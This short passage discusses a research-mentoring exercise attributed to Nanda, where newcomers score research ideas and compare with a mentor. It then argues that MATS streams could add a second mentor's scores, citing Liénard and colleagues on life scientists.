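Nanda encourages newcomers to learn a mentor's taste by imitating it. In one exercise, they privately score a list of research ideas out of ten, compare their scores with the mentor's, and talk to the mentor to try to work out why any large differences arose. Scoring first at least gives newcomers an opinion of their own to defend. But he presents the exercise as a way to learn from the mentor, when a large difference could also mean that the mentor is wrong.

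A second mentor would make the exercise more useful, because the newcomer could see where two experienced people disagree. Liénard and colleagues found that life scientists did better when their two mentors worked on different topics. MATS could similarly ask someone from another stream to score each pair's ideas before the pair commits to a project. This would take little time, and Nanda's stream could adopt it without getting smaller.
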